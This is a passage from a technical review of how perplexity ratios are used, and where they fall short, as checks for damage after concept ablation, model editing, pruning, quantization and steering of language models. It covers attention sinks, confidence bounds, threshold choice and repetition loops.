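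Even at half strength, the edit raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity by 617% when applied to every position. Editing fewer layers made the increase smaller in many models but usually left more of the coupling intact.

Some damage also remained after the ratio had returned almost to 1. Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% of its answers to single questions, compared with 72% when the edit covered every position.

The best predictor of how much editing every position raised perplexity was the direction's overlap with the first principal component of ordinary-text activations, the axis along which they vary most. This overlap was small in every model. Gemma-2-27B had the highest squared cosine, 0.024, which puts the two directions about 81 degrees apart. For most models, the value was between 0.001 and 0.004.

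It's odd that this measure predicts the damage so well, because its calculation leaves out the first token, and editing that token caused most of the damage. The distance the edit moved the first token's activation was almost uncorrelated with the damage (a rank correlation of 0.01). The overlap may be useful for spotting risky directions in advance, but a correlation across 19 models doesn't explain how the damage happens.

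### Why the first token matters so much

Part of the explanation is attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several attention heads. At every position, a head spreads its attention over the tokens so far, and the shares must add up to one, even when none of those tokens has useful information. In many models, most of that attention then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

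The first token is a natural place for this because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can attend to it, but it can't attend to any of them. Its activation therefore can't depend on the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes it as working like a bias, a constant built into the model's calculations.

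Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the attention sink keeps the model from mixing information from different tokens too much. A head that attends to the first token adds little to the current position. Other researchers think the model stores information in the sink to retrieve later, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

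Models can fail badly without the sink. To save memory on long texts, software can keep only the most recent tokens available to the attention heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an experiment by Xiao and colleagues in which perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were no longer available. Keeping just four of those tokens prevented the jump.

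Sun and colleagues traced the effect to a few very large activations, which they call massive activations. An activation counts as massive if it is larger than 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. LLaMA2-13B had only two, both at the first token. Setting them to zero at one layer raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729, which is an increase in loss of about 7 nats per token. Setting the same number of ordinary-sized activations to zero had no effect.

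Sun and colleagues also replaced the massive activations with their average values, and perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model evidently depends on these activations being present, but they don't carry information about the particular text. This suggests how the ablation in *Written Once, Read Differently* damaged the model. It set every token's component along the direction to the average for ordinary tokens. That average excludes the first token and can be very different from the first token's usual value. Using the first token's own average might have avoided most of the damage.

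Models vary widely in how much they depend on massive activations. When Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing test on more models, perplexity rose from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. They found no clear way to predict which models would break.

Even a model that depends heavily on its massive activations may tolerate a particular ablation. Zeroing these activations in Mistral-7B-v0.3 raised its perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million. Yet in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ablating the coupling direction at every position in the same model raised perplexity by only 1.4%, presumably because that direction carries little of what the model needs from the attention sink. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on perplexity for each combination of model and direction.

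Changing the held-out text won't avoid the problem. Sinks appear even on random sequences of tokens, according to earlier work cited in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026). But the sink isn't always at the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the start when there is a BOS token, and at the first full stop when there isn't. Sparing the first token could therefore protect the wrong position if the BOS token is missing. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), moving the BOS token to the 16th position created a sink there, and the first position kept its own.

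An alternative is to spare every token with an unusually large activation. *Written Once, Read Differently* tried this with a threshold of ten times the median length, but Gemma-2-27B still had a perplexity ratio of 2.61, compared with 1.10 when only the first token was spared. The threshold may have been too high, because this model's first-token activation averages only 10.1 times the typical length and may have fallen below ten times in some layers.

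Researchers who ablate activations should calculate the ratio twice, once with the edit applied at every position and once with the first token skipped. If skipping the first token lowers the ratio sharply and the concept stays suppressed, they can use that version. Permanent weight edits don't offer this option, since the same weights process every token.

### The autoencoder's own error

Ablating an SAE feature can raise perplexity for a reason unrelated to the concept. If the edit replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, perplexity would probably rise even if no feature were ablated.

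Hoang and colleagues measured the effects of single features against the model running with the full SAE reconstruction, and this SAE-on baseline works for perplexity too. The researcher runs the original model, the model with the full reconstruction, and the model with the reconstruction minus the feature.

Suppose the three log-losses are 2.00, 2.15 and 2.18 nats per token. Reconstruction alone multiplies perplexity by 1.16, and removing the feature multiplies it by only another 1.03. The ratios multiply because the increases in log-loss add up. The overall ratio is therefore e^0.18, or 1.20, which makes the edit look fairly damaging even though most of the increase comes from reconstruction.

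Both figures are useful, because the 1.03 measures how much removing the feature raises perplexity, and the 1.20 measures the increase for anybody who runs the edited model. The suppression score also needs an SAE-on baseline, because a poor reconstruction could weaken the concept before the researcher removes any feature.

The researcher can keep the reconstruction error out of the model by subtracting only the feature's own contribution from the original activation, as in the privacy experiments described earlier. Harel-Canada and Sahai similarly use the autoencoder to find directions, then add those directions to the original activations. At strength zero, edits like these leave the model unchanged, so the original model is the right baseline.

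If the full reconstruction is necessary, it's worth checking the first token separately, because an error there could greatly increase perplexity even if the autoencoder is accurate everywhere else.

### Text that contains the concept

Perplexity should rise on text about the removed concept. Consider a 200-token passage in which four tokens state a fact the edit is meant to remove. Suppose the original model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9, and a perfectly targeted edit lowers each to 0.01 and changes nothing else. The loss on each of the four tokens rises by 4.5 nats, which raises the average over the passage by 0.09 nats and gives a perplexity ratio of 1.09.

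A mildly damaged model whose loss rose by 0.09 nats on every token would have the same ratio. With a strict threshold, such as 1.05, a perplexity gate would reject both edits, even though one worked perfectly. A stronger edit would also have a higher ratio, because the loss grows as the fact becomes less likely.

This is a practical problem for broad concepts. An encyclopedia has articles about diseases and poisons, and plenty of stories involve deception. Researchers can use a keyword list or a classifier to separate the passages that contain the concept, then report a ratio for each group. They should separate the passages before running the edited model. If they set passages aside because perplexity rose on them, they could also discard evidence of collapse.

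Passages about the concept can still help distinguish a targeted edit from general damage. A targeted edit should raise perplexity mostly on words that depend on the concept, leaving punctuation and common words about as predictable as before. General damage should make those ordinary words less predictable too. In the example above, the median token's loss doesn't change under the targeted edit but rises by 0.09 nats in the damaged model.

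A ratio close to 1 on these passages suggests that the model still has the knowledge. Such a ratio is much less informative when the ablation targets a behaviour. Few words in encyclopedia articles depend on whether a model sticks to its earlier answers, so removing that habit should hardly affect perplexity on those articles.

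## Choosing the threshold and knowing what it certifies

An edit that raises perplexity by 9% passes a cutoff of 1.15 but fails a cutoff of 1.05. Researchers have to choose the cutoff themselves, and published cutoffs vary widely.

### Cutoffs in use

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses a perplexity ratio of 1.05 as its cutoff. The method tries to make a behaviour easier to study by concentrating it in fewer of the connections between a model's parts. Each round cuts the least important connections and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to compensate. The software keeps the result only if accuracy on the behaviour falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on a fixed set of 320 prompts rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries a smaller cut. It also abandons a round midway if the perplexity ratio goes above 2.0. This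 gate works the same way as one for concept ablation, although it approves rounds of pruning.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tests how little damage it takes to break a model by switching off more and more neurons in two models that describe images. It counts a model as collapsed when perplexity on its generated text rises tenfold and the text no longer matches the image. But it measures the rise from the previous step, not from the original model. If three steps in a row each multiplied perplexity by 5, none of them would count as collapse, even though perplexity would be 125 times its original value.

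*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that change single facts stored in a model's weights, and treats any perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. That threshold is 15 times the original perplexity for GPT-2-XL, 20 times for GPT-J and 27 times for Llama2-7B. The ratio also depends on the text. Llama2-7B starts at 37 on the paper's test sentences, which are isolated and average 23 words, but Owen and colleagues measured about 5 for the same model on Wikipedia articles.

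*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) looks for the same kind of broken edit without perplexity. It measures how much the edit changed the weights and how varied the words are across ten generated texts, since a model that repeats one word will have very low variety.

| Source | Sign of damage | Compared with | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senthil Kumar | Ratio above 1.05, or above 2.0 midway through a round | Original model | 320 prompts from five domains | Decide whether to keep a round of pruning |
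| Lu and colleagues | Tenfold rise, plus a low image-match score | Previous step | Descriptions written by the model | Find how many neurons it takes to break a model |
| Yang and colleagues | Perplexity above 1,000 | Nothing, since the number is fixed | 50 or 1,000 short sentences | Find edits that break a model |
| *Rebuilding ROME* | Low variety of words, large change to the weights | Ordinary edits | Ten texts written by the model | Find edits that break a model |

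None of these thresholds is standard. A study of a steering-based watermark uses 1.15, and another study limits KL divergence to 0.1 instead of using perplexity.

The choice of cutoff hardly matters for the worst failures. Senthil Kumar also tried several ordinary training methods, and one of them, REINFORCE, multiplied perplexity on the 320 prompts by 6,336, which would fail at any cutoff in the table. Standard fine-tuning gave a ratio of 1.37, which fails at 1.05 and would pass at 2.0. Most disagreements about the cutoff will be over edits like this one, which do some damage but leave a working model.

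### Calibrating perplexity against task scores

A cutoff would be easier to defend if researchers knew how much ability a model loses at each ratio. Yang and colleagues made the main attempt to measure this in 2024. They wanted to know whether perplexity could replace benchmarks, which are slow to run after every edit.

They deliberately damaged GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7B with several editing methods to make 23 versions of each. Twenty had perplexities spread as evenly as possible between the original value and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The number of edits needed varied a lot. A single edit with the ROME method raised Llama's perplexity to 9,613, whereas 18 edits with another method raised it only to 97.

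Every version was then tested on three benchmarks: choosing the answer that makes physical sense from two options (PIQA), choosing the right ending from four (HellaSwag), and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). The Llama versions were also tested on part of MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions), and SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension).

Scores generally fell as perplexity rose, and every rank correlation was significant at p < 0.01. The correlations were weaker for Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0 because those scores soon fell to chance level. With 23 versions, a rank correlation of about 0.53 is enough to reach significance, but the result still supports using perplexity to detect severe damage.

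The study also shows that locality, a check that takes less compute and that editing researchers often report, can fail badly. Locality measures whether the model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2-XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model had perfect locality, but its perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and its PIQA score fell from 70.8% to 54.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto and got the worst possible locality score, yet perplexity and PIQA hardly changed.

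A measure of repetition didn't clearly separate these two models either (612 for the broken one and 643 for the other). So a check based on repetition, like the one in *Rebuilding ROME*, could miss gibberish that isn't repetitive.

Yang and colleagues then used the cutoff of 1,000 to search for single ROME edits that break a model. In a dataset of about 22,000 edits, they found 77 for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7B. They suggest that earlier researchers missed such cases because they tested only a sample of edits or reported averages.

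### Why this doesn't justify a cutoff of 1.05

For Llama2-7B, a ratio of 1.05 would mean a perplexity of 39. If the versions were evenly spaced between 37 and 1,000, they were about 50 apart, so even the least damaged version had more than double the original perplexity. The experiment would then provide no evidence about an edit that raises perplexity by 5%.

The correlation can't fill this gap, because it describes the whole range. Suppose the task scores put the 23 versions in exactly the expected order, except that the three with the lowest perplexity were reversed. The rank correlation would still have a magnitude of 0.996, even though perplexity would misorder every pair among those three. Yang and colleagues say they intend perplexity for monitoring drastic changes in an edited model, and they don't claim that it can make such fine distinctions.

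Their own results suggest that a perplexity cutoff of 1,000 is much too lenient for approving an edit. After 107 edits with MEMIT, Llama2-7B had a perplexity of 99.8, which is 2.7 times the original but only a tenth of the cutoff. Its LAMBADA score fell from 68% to 49%, and its Natural Questions score fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. After the same 107 edits with ROME, perplexity was 1.007 times the original and the LAMBADA score fell by only 0.9 points. A sensible cutoff for these models might therefore be between 1.01 and 2.7 times the original perplexity.

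Other experiments fall inside that range but don't narrow it down. Senthil Kumar's models had a median ratio of 1.09 on WikiText-2 and lost 5 to 7 points on LAMBADA. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Qwen3-32B had a ratio of 1.81 and lost only 0.3 points on MMLU. The comparison isn't clean because the models and tests differ, but it seems doubtful that any fixed ratio corresponds to the same loss of ability everywhere.

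To calibrate a cutoff near 1.05, researchers would need many edits with ratios between 1.00 and about 1.3, made with the ablation method they plan to use. They would also need large capability tests. An accuracy of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points, so they could easily miss a one-point loss. Comparing the two models question by question makes small losses easier to detect, because most answers don't change.

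Without such a calibration, the threshold of 1.05 is a judgement about how much damage to accept. Passing it shows that the average loss on one text rose by no more than 0.049 nats per token.

### The same cutoff on a different text

The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of threshold. All of Senthil Kumar's final models passed the 1.05 gate on the 320 prompts. They were then tested on WikiText-2, which the pruning software never used. The experiment had 32 combinations of model and behaviour, each run with three random seeds. On WikiText-2, the ratio was above 1.05 in 19 of 32 combinations with the first seed, 19 of 31 with the second and 18 of 32 with the third. In total, 56 of the 95 models would have failed the gate on this text, and the worst had a ratio of 1.74.

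The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Of the 320 prompts, 80 are Python functions, 80 are sentences in which the model has to work out who receives something, 80 are maths problems, 40 come from a history task, and only 40 are general prose. The Python and recipient prompts come from the training data and match two of the four behaviours in the experiment. Training on one of these behaviours could therefore keep perplexity low on similar prompts but not elsewhere, as a retention term can.

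In the Gemma models, training improved perplexity on the 320 prompts, so the gate rarely rejected a cut. In the other model families, it rejected 15% to 20% of proposed cuts. Senthil Kumar didn't calibrate the gate separately for each model. The gate also missed some damage close to the target. Harder versions of the recipient sentences got worse in three of the four families.

Averaging over a mixture of texts can hide damage even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a quarter of the tokens resemble the training data and their loss falls by 0.10 nats, while the loss on the other three quarters rises by 0.08. The average loss rises by 0.035 nats, so the model passes with a perplexity ratio of 1.036, even though the ratio on those three quarters alone is 1.083, which would fail.

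It's therefore better to apply the cutoff to each kind of text separately. Prose, code and maths would each need enough documents for a reliable measurement, and the researcher would have to say in advance whether an edit must pass on all of them. Anyone who reports a ratio should also name the text it was measured on, because "below 1.05" means little otherwise.

### Testing the upper bound

A measured ratio is an estimate from a sample of documents. If an edit's true increase in loss is exactly at the limit of 0.049 nats, the sample average will fall below the limit, and the edit will pass, about half the time. An edit slightly worse than the limit will pass nearly as often.

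The way to avoid this is to calculate an upper confidence bound for the increase and require the bound, rather than the average, to be below the limit. For a one-sided 95% bound,

upper bound = m + 1.645 × s / √n

where m is the mean increase in log-loss across documents, s is the standard deviation of that increase and n is the number of documents. An edit whose true increase is at the limit now has only about a 5% chance of passing.

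Suppose the mean increase is 0.03 nats, so the measured ratio is 1.03, and the standard deviation across documents is 0.2. With 100 documents, the bound is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.063 nats. This is above ln 1.05 = 0.049, so the edit fails. With 1,000 documents, the bound is 0.040 and the same edit passes. The minimum needed to pass is about 307 documents.

If an edit fails with 100 documents, the sample is too small to rule out excessive damage, but the edit may still be acceptable. The researcher can plan for this by choosing a larger sample from the start. With a test for a statistically significant increase in perplexity, the researcher has the opposite incentive, because a smaller sample makes it easier to find nothing. With 10 documents and the same standard deviation, a mean increase of 0.10 nats wouldn't be significant at the 5% level, so a researcher could report "no significant increase"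 for a perplexity ratio of 1.105.

Senthil Kumar requires the one-sided 95% lower bound on behaviour accuracy to pass, but the software compares the measured perplexity ratio directly with 1.05, without a confidence bound. If the increase varied by 0.2 nats across the 320 prompts, as in the example, the measured ratio would have to be 1.031 or lower for its upper bound to pass.

With 50 documents, the margin of error alone would be 0.047 nats, nearly the whole allowance. So a set of 50 sentences, the size Yang and colleagues used for their search, can work well for finding models with a perplexity above 1,000 and still be almost useless for a cutoff of 1.05.

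The calculation should use the number of documents as the sample size, not the number of tokens. Tokens from the same article share a topic and style, so 100,000 tokens from ten articles are much less informative than the same number from a thousand. Treating every token as independent would make the bound far too tight.

If the documents differ in length, the researcher can use a bootstrap instead of the formula. This means drawing documents at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the ratio over all their tokens. After a few thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of the ratios is the upper bound. Neither method can detect damage that is missing from the sample. If an edit breaks the model on 1% of documents, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

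Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a researcher tried 20 edits that were all exactly at the limit, each on fresh documents, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The chance is smaller when every attempt uses the same documents, because the results tend to be correlated, but it is still more than 5%. Senthil Kumar's software made a median of 32 decisions per run, and its perplexity checks always used the same prompts, so some final ratios may look slightly better than they should.

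### Fixing the cutoff and reporting a curve

Researchers should fix the cutoff, the text, the number of documents and the positions that the edit covers before the first measurement. Choosing a cutoff of 1.15 after measuring a ratio of 1.12 doesn't test anything. Senthil Kumar fixed the 5% tolerance before the main runs.

Fixing the threshold in advance doesn't make it the right number, and it can still determine the results. On the Python task, accuracy stayed at 100% until the perplexity gate stopped the pruning. With a cutoff of 1.10, the software might have found smaller sets of connections for that task, which would have looked more impressive.

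Researchers can deal with this by measuring the suppression score and the increase in log-loss at several strengths, then plotting one against the other. Readers who prefer a different cutoff can then find the suppression it would allow.

A curve also allows a fair comparison of methods. Suppose method A removes 60% of a concept with a ratio of 1.04, and method B removes 90% with a ratio of 1.12. Only A passes a cutoff of 1.05. But if B at a lower strength removes 70% with a ratio of 1.04, B is the better method even under that cutoff.

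*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of removing a concept from a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model. The concepts were labels the model assigns, such as parts of speech or the topics of news stories. Full masking sets a neuron to zero if it is highly active for the target concept. The other four suppress neurons only partly or only some of the time. Range masking, for example, sets a neuron to zero only when its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept.

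Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), calculates the probability that each value came from the target concept rather than another, then reduces the value by that proportion. If the target is nouns, the only other concept is verbs, and a value is three times as common for nouns as for verbs, the probability is 0.75 and APP keeps a quarter of the value. It leaves values that are unusual for the target unchanged.

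The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. Falls in accuracy are in percentage points, and the last column gives the absolute rise in perplexity.

| Concepts and where the edit acts | Method | Fall on target concept | Average fall on other concepts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, model's own neurons | Full masking | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.91 |
| News topics, model's own neurons | APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
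| Parts of speech, model's own neurons | Full masking | 71.0 | 59.4 | 22.87 |
| Parts of speech, model's own neurons | Range masking | 69.9 | 54.7 | 2.26 |
| Parts of speech, model's own neurons | APP | 27.6 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech, SAE features | Full masking | 67.6 | 67.6 | 1.71 |
| Parts of speech, SAE features | APP | 58.1 | 27.8 | 0.34 |

Full masking raised perplexity more than any other method in every comparison. On news topics, APP is clearly better because it removes more of the target, does less harm to the other topics and raises perplexity much less.

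The comparison on parts of speech is harder to judge. With the model's own neurons, APP raised perplexity by only 0.57, compared with 22.87 for full masking, but it also removed much less of the target. Full masking of fewer neurons might have produced the same 27.6-point fall with a similar rise in perplexity. Fereidouni and colleagues ran each method at one setting, so we can't tell from their results. They could have plotted perplexity against target removal for each method by varying the share of neurons that full masking covers and multiplying APP's probabilities by different numbers between 0 and 1.

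Range masking is easier to compare with full masking because the two removed almost the same amount of the target. Full masking removed 1.1 points more but raised perplexity about ten times as much. A researcher who saw both results would have little reason to choose full masking.

The results with SAE features show why the curve should also include the effect on other concepts. Full masking lowered accuracy on the target part of speech by 67.6 points, but accuracy on the others fell by the same amount, so the edit wasn't selective at all. A plot of suppression against perplexity would show only a large drop in target accuracy and a perplexity increase of only 1.71.

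Whether a perplexity rise of 1.71 would pass a perplexity gate depends on the model's original perplexity. The ratio of new to original perplexity is 1.17 if the original was 10, and 1.03 if it was 50. Reporting the increase in log-loss avoids this problem and makes curves for different models easier to compare.

The strengths on the curve need to be close together because damage can appear suddenly. Senthil Kumar chose a strict cutoff over a gradual penalty partly because performance can stay stable for many rounds and then collapse after a single cut. Lu and colleagues found an extreme example in LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model. When it described pictures of cars, perplexity stayed stable with up to four neurons switched off, although the descriptions were already getting worse. With five switched off, perplexity was 8,560, compared with 2.26 originally. Perplexity at four neurons gave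 no warning of the collapse at five. Testing a few strengths just above the chosen one would show how close it is to such a collapse.

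## Damage that a passing ratio does not show

An edit can pass a cutoff of 1.05 and still leave the model badly damaged. The damage may affect only a few tokens, or appear only when the model writes its own text. The held-out text may also never trigger the edit, or may be unrelated to the abilities the edit harmed.

### A few badly damaged tokens

Suppose an edit makes the model 10 nats worse at one token in every 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. A loss of 10 nats divides a token's probability by about 22,000, so a word the model used to expect half the time becomes almost impossible. But the average loss rises by only 10/1,000 = 0.01 nats, and

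perplexity ratio = e^0.01 = 1.01

Four such tokens in every 1,000 would give a ratio of 1.04, which still passes. Small improvements on other tokens can hide the damage completely. With one such token in every 1,000, the ratio would be 1.00 if the other 999 each improved by 0.01 nats.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) looked for this kind of narrow damage in quantized models. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Like concept ablation, it can damage a model, and people often use perplexity to check the result. The experiment covered 27 models at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. Each model had to use 429 rare English words in sentences and, in a separate test, define them.

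In small models, compression reduced the ability to define words more than the ability to include them in sentences. Before compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After the strongest compression, its answer was that "dirge" wasn't an official English word, yet it still generated sentences such as "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Its correct definitions fell from 362 to 204, a loss of 43.6%, while its success at including the words in sentences fell by only 2.1%.

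Singh and colleagues also measured perplexity on WikiText-2 for nine series of compressed models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity ratio | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3-bit | 1.09 | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2-bit | 1.26 | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit | 1.45 | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 2-bit | 1.48 | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unsloth's version | 2-bit | 1.94 | 43.6% |

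The 2-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B have almost the same ratio, but Granite lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions. Any cutoff that accepts the 2-bit Qwen2.5-7B also accepts Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lost a fifth of its definitions. The original perplexity doesn't help either. Two other models had perplexities of 24.8 and 25.0, but one could define 60.4% of the words and the other only 29.1%.

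Perplexity was still informative in this experiment, since its rise across the nine 2-bit models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the loss of definitions. One of the nine was completely broken, which was obvious from the rise in its perplexity from 9.04 to 21,797. All nine had ratios of at least 1.18, so a gate at 1.05 or 1.15 would have rejected them all. The study is good evidence that researchers can't use the ratio to determine how much of a particular ability a model has lost, but it doesn't include a model that passed a strict gate after losing many word meanings.

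In an experiment by Duan, summarised by Singh and colleagues, a 7-bit version of Gemma-2-2B had lower perplexity than the original even though 18.7% of its active SAE features had degraded. That model would pass any perplexity gate. However, a degraded feature doesn't necessarily change what a model writes, so this is weaker evidence of a lost ability than a wrong definition from the model would be.

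The ratio is a poor measure of damage to rare words, partly because ordinary text contains so few of them. The median word on the list occurs about 219 times in a billion words. If all 429 words occurred at that rate, the 51,200 tokens in the perplexity test would contain about five occurrences in total.

Researchers can look for concentrated damage by keeping the change in loss for every token instead of only the average. For example, they could count the tokens whose loss rose by more than 3 nats, which means their probability fell to less than 5% of its original value. The median and even the 99th percentile would miss the damage in the example above, because it affects only 0.1% of tokens. Printing the tokens with the largest increases, along with their context, may reveal what they have in common, such as being surnames or closing brackets.

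A measurement on a text can only find damage to words that appear in it. To check other words, the researcher has to ask the model about them directly, and the definition test is a good template. Singh and colleagues included 100 common words as a control. Granite lost 43.6% of its definitions of rare words but only 12.0% of its definitions of common words, and the loss for common words wasn't statistically significant. They also compared each word with itself before and after compression. This showed that Granite lost 179 definitions and gained 21, while the totals would have shown only a net loss of 158.

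The scoring needs checking too. An early version accepted only one synonym per word, so it would have marked many correct definitions wrong even before compression. The uncompressed models scored between 19% and 46% with that version, and between 62% and 94% when the scoring accepted about seven synonyms per word and matched word endings more loosely.

### Text that repeats itself

Looping text can have low perplexity, as the "crefactor" example showed. Pletenev (2026) encountered this problem in *Perturbation, Not Provenance* while testing a watermark that steers a model by adding a vector in a chosen direction to its activations at every position. The vector's length is a fraction α of the activation's length. Pletenev generated 600 replies of up to 150 tokens at each setting and compared their perplexity with that of ordinary replies. A setting counted as fluent enough to use if the ratio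 was within 1.15.

When Pletenev steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language with α = 0.6, one reply in ten collapsed into repetition, such as "singular and singularly singular and singularly singular", even though the ratio was 1.15 and the watermark was very easy to detect. Scoring with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a ratio of 1.13, so an independent scorer would not have revealed the problem either.

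Loops can even hide other damage by lowering the average log-loss. Suppose ordinary replies have a log-loss of 2.00 nats per token before an edit. After the edit, nine replies in ten have a log-loss of 2.32, which alone would give a ratio of 1.38, and the tenth is a loop with a log-loss of 0.50. If all the replies are the same length, the average is 2.14 and the ratio is 1.15.

Pletenev also found ratios below 1. Formal steering of the same Qwen model at α = 0.4 gave 0.72, apparently because the replies became more generic. A gate with only an upper limit would treat this as no damage at all, so Pletenev uses a two-sided measure of distortion:

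d = |ln(perplexity ratio)|

A ratio of 0.72 gives d = 0.33, the same as a ratio of 1.39. But d doesn't catch the loops either. At α = 0.6, where the replies loop, d is only 0.14, so this setting looks less distorted than the weaker one. The ratio rose from 0.72 to 1.15 between these two strengths and probably passed through 1, where d would be zero.

Pletenev addresses this by checking for repetition separately, excluding a setting if more than 5% of its replies are empty or have fewer than half of their word 4-grams distinct. A 4-gram is a run of four consecutive words, so a 100-word reply contains 97 of them. If the reply repeats one five-word phrase throughout, only 5 of the 97 are distinct, well below half. This rule removed two Qwen settings. For the Llama model, it removed nothing that a perplexity limit of ten times the baseline hadn't already removed.

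The 4-gram test can miss a loop that starts late. Suppose a reply is normal for 60 words, then repeats a four-word phrase for the last 40. It has 64 different 4-grams out of 97, or 66%, so it passes. Running the same test on the last 40 words alone would catch the loop.

Different kinds of repetition can also require different detectors. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares two. The first flags immediately repeated words, long runs of the same character and very short replies. The second measures diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, relative to unsteered replies. In one setting, the first detector flagged 30.6% of replies even though diversity was 95% of the unsteered level. In another, it flagged none, but diversity was only 35% of the unsteered level because the model kept reusing phrases in otherwise grammatical text.

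Whichever detector researchers choose, they should also run it on the unedited model, with the same software. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's test conversations fell into loops in software that allows activation edits, with or without the ablation. The same weights looped in under 1% of conversations in the usual software. A researcher who compared the ablated model with an original run in the usual software would have blamed the ablation for nearly all of those loops. With a fixed limit of 5%, a researcher would have rejected even the unedited model when it ran in the editing software.

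Perplexity on generated text sometimes rises along with repetition. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), strong steering of Gemma-2 2B sharply increased both, and safeguards that reduced repetition to about a third also reduced perplexity from 82 to 30. But *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes 1-billion-parameter models that had low perplexity but wrote phrases like "contentment contentment". In the same experiment, stronger steering slightly lowered Gemma-2-2B's perplexity while its text stayed coherent. Low perplexity can therefore occur with either coherent or broken text.

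Perplexity on fixed text also misses looping because the model never has to continue its own output. So a gate based on Wikipedia articles also needs a set of replies, preferably generated with the same prompts and sampling settings as the suppression test. The set can't be too small, because if a model loops on one reply in ten, a sample of 20 will contain no loops 12% of the time.

### Edits that the held-out text never triggers

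If an edit never acts on the held-out text, the ratio is exactly 1.00. This can happen even when the software works properly, because many edits are conditional. For example, switching off an SAE feature changes nothing on tokens where the feature is already inactive, as long as the method keeps the original activation.

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000. A sample of 25,600 tokens would contain 2.56 active tokens on average, and if they occur independently, there's an 8% chance that it would contain none. Suppose also that each time the edit acts, it raises the loss on the next 20 tokens by 0.5 nats each, or 10 nats in total. With the average number of active tokens, the sample's perplexity ratio is 1.001. On text where the feature is active every 50 tokens, the same edit adds an average of 0.2 nats per token, for a ratio of 1.22.

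Some edits have an explicit threshold. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, describe one for activations of length one:

h′ = h − s(α) (h · v) v

Here v is the concept's direction, and α is the cosine between h and v, or zero if the cosine is negative. The strength s(α) is zero below a chosen threshold and increases above it. If the strength rises linearly from 0 at a cosine of 0.5 to 1 at a cosine of 1, an activation with a cosine of 0.75 loses half of its component along v. Activations with a cosine of 0.4 or a negative cosine don't change. If every activation in the held-out text has a cosine below 0.5, the perplexity test amounts to comparing the original model with itself.

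A ratio of 1.00 is still reassuring for anyone who will only use the model on similar text, but it provides no evidence about what happens when the edit acts. Researchers should also report the share of tokens where the edit changes the activation, both on the held-out text and on text about the target concept. A plain projection changes almost every activation slightly, so that share is close to 100% everywhere, and the average size of the change divided by the activation's length is more useful.

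A quick test is to increase the strength tenfold and measure the ratio again. If it's still exactly 1.00, the edit probably isn't acting on that text. The researcher then needs text that triggers the edit but isn't about the concept. A feature for weapons, for example, might also respond to kitchen knives or sports reports. To find such text, the researcher can run the original model over a large collection and select passages where the feature is active. Because this selection doesn't use the edited model's loss, it won't favour passages that the edit damaged or spared.

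### Damage to neighbouring concepts

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* shows how an edit can harm related concepts, using a network small enough to examine completely. The network is an autoencoder that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and is trained to reproduce the colour from them. During training, the researchers anchored red to the first number so they would know where to find it. They then removed red either by suppression, which projects the red direction out of the activation while the network runs, or by permanent removal, which sets to zero the weights that write to and read from the red dimension.

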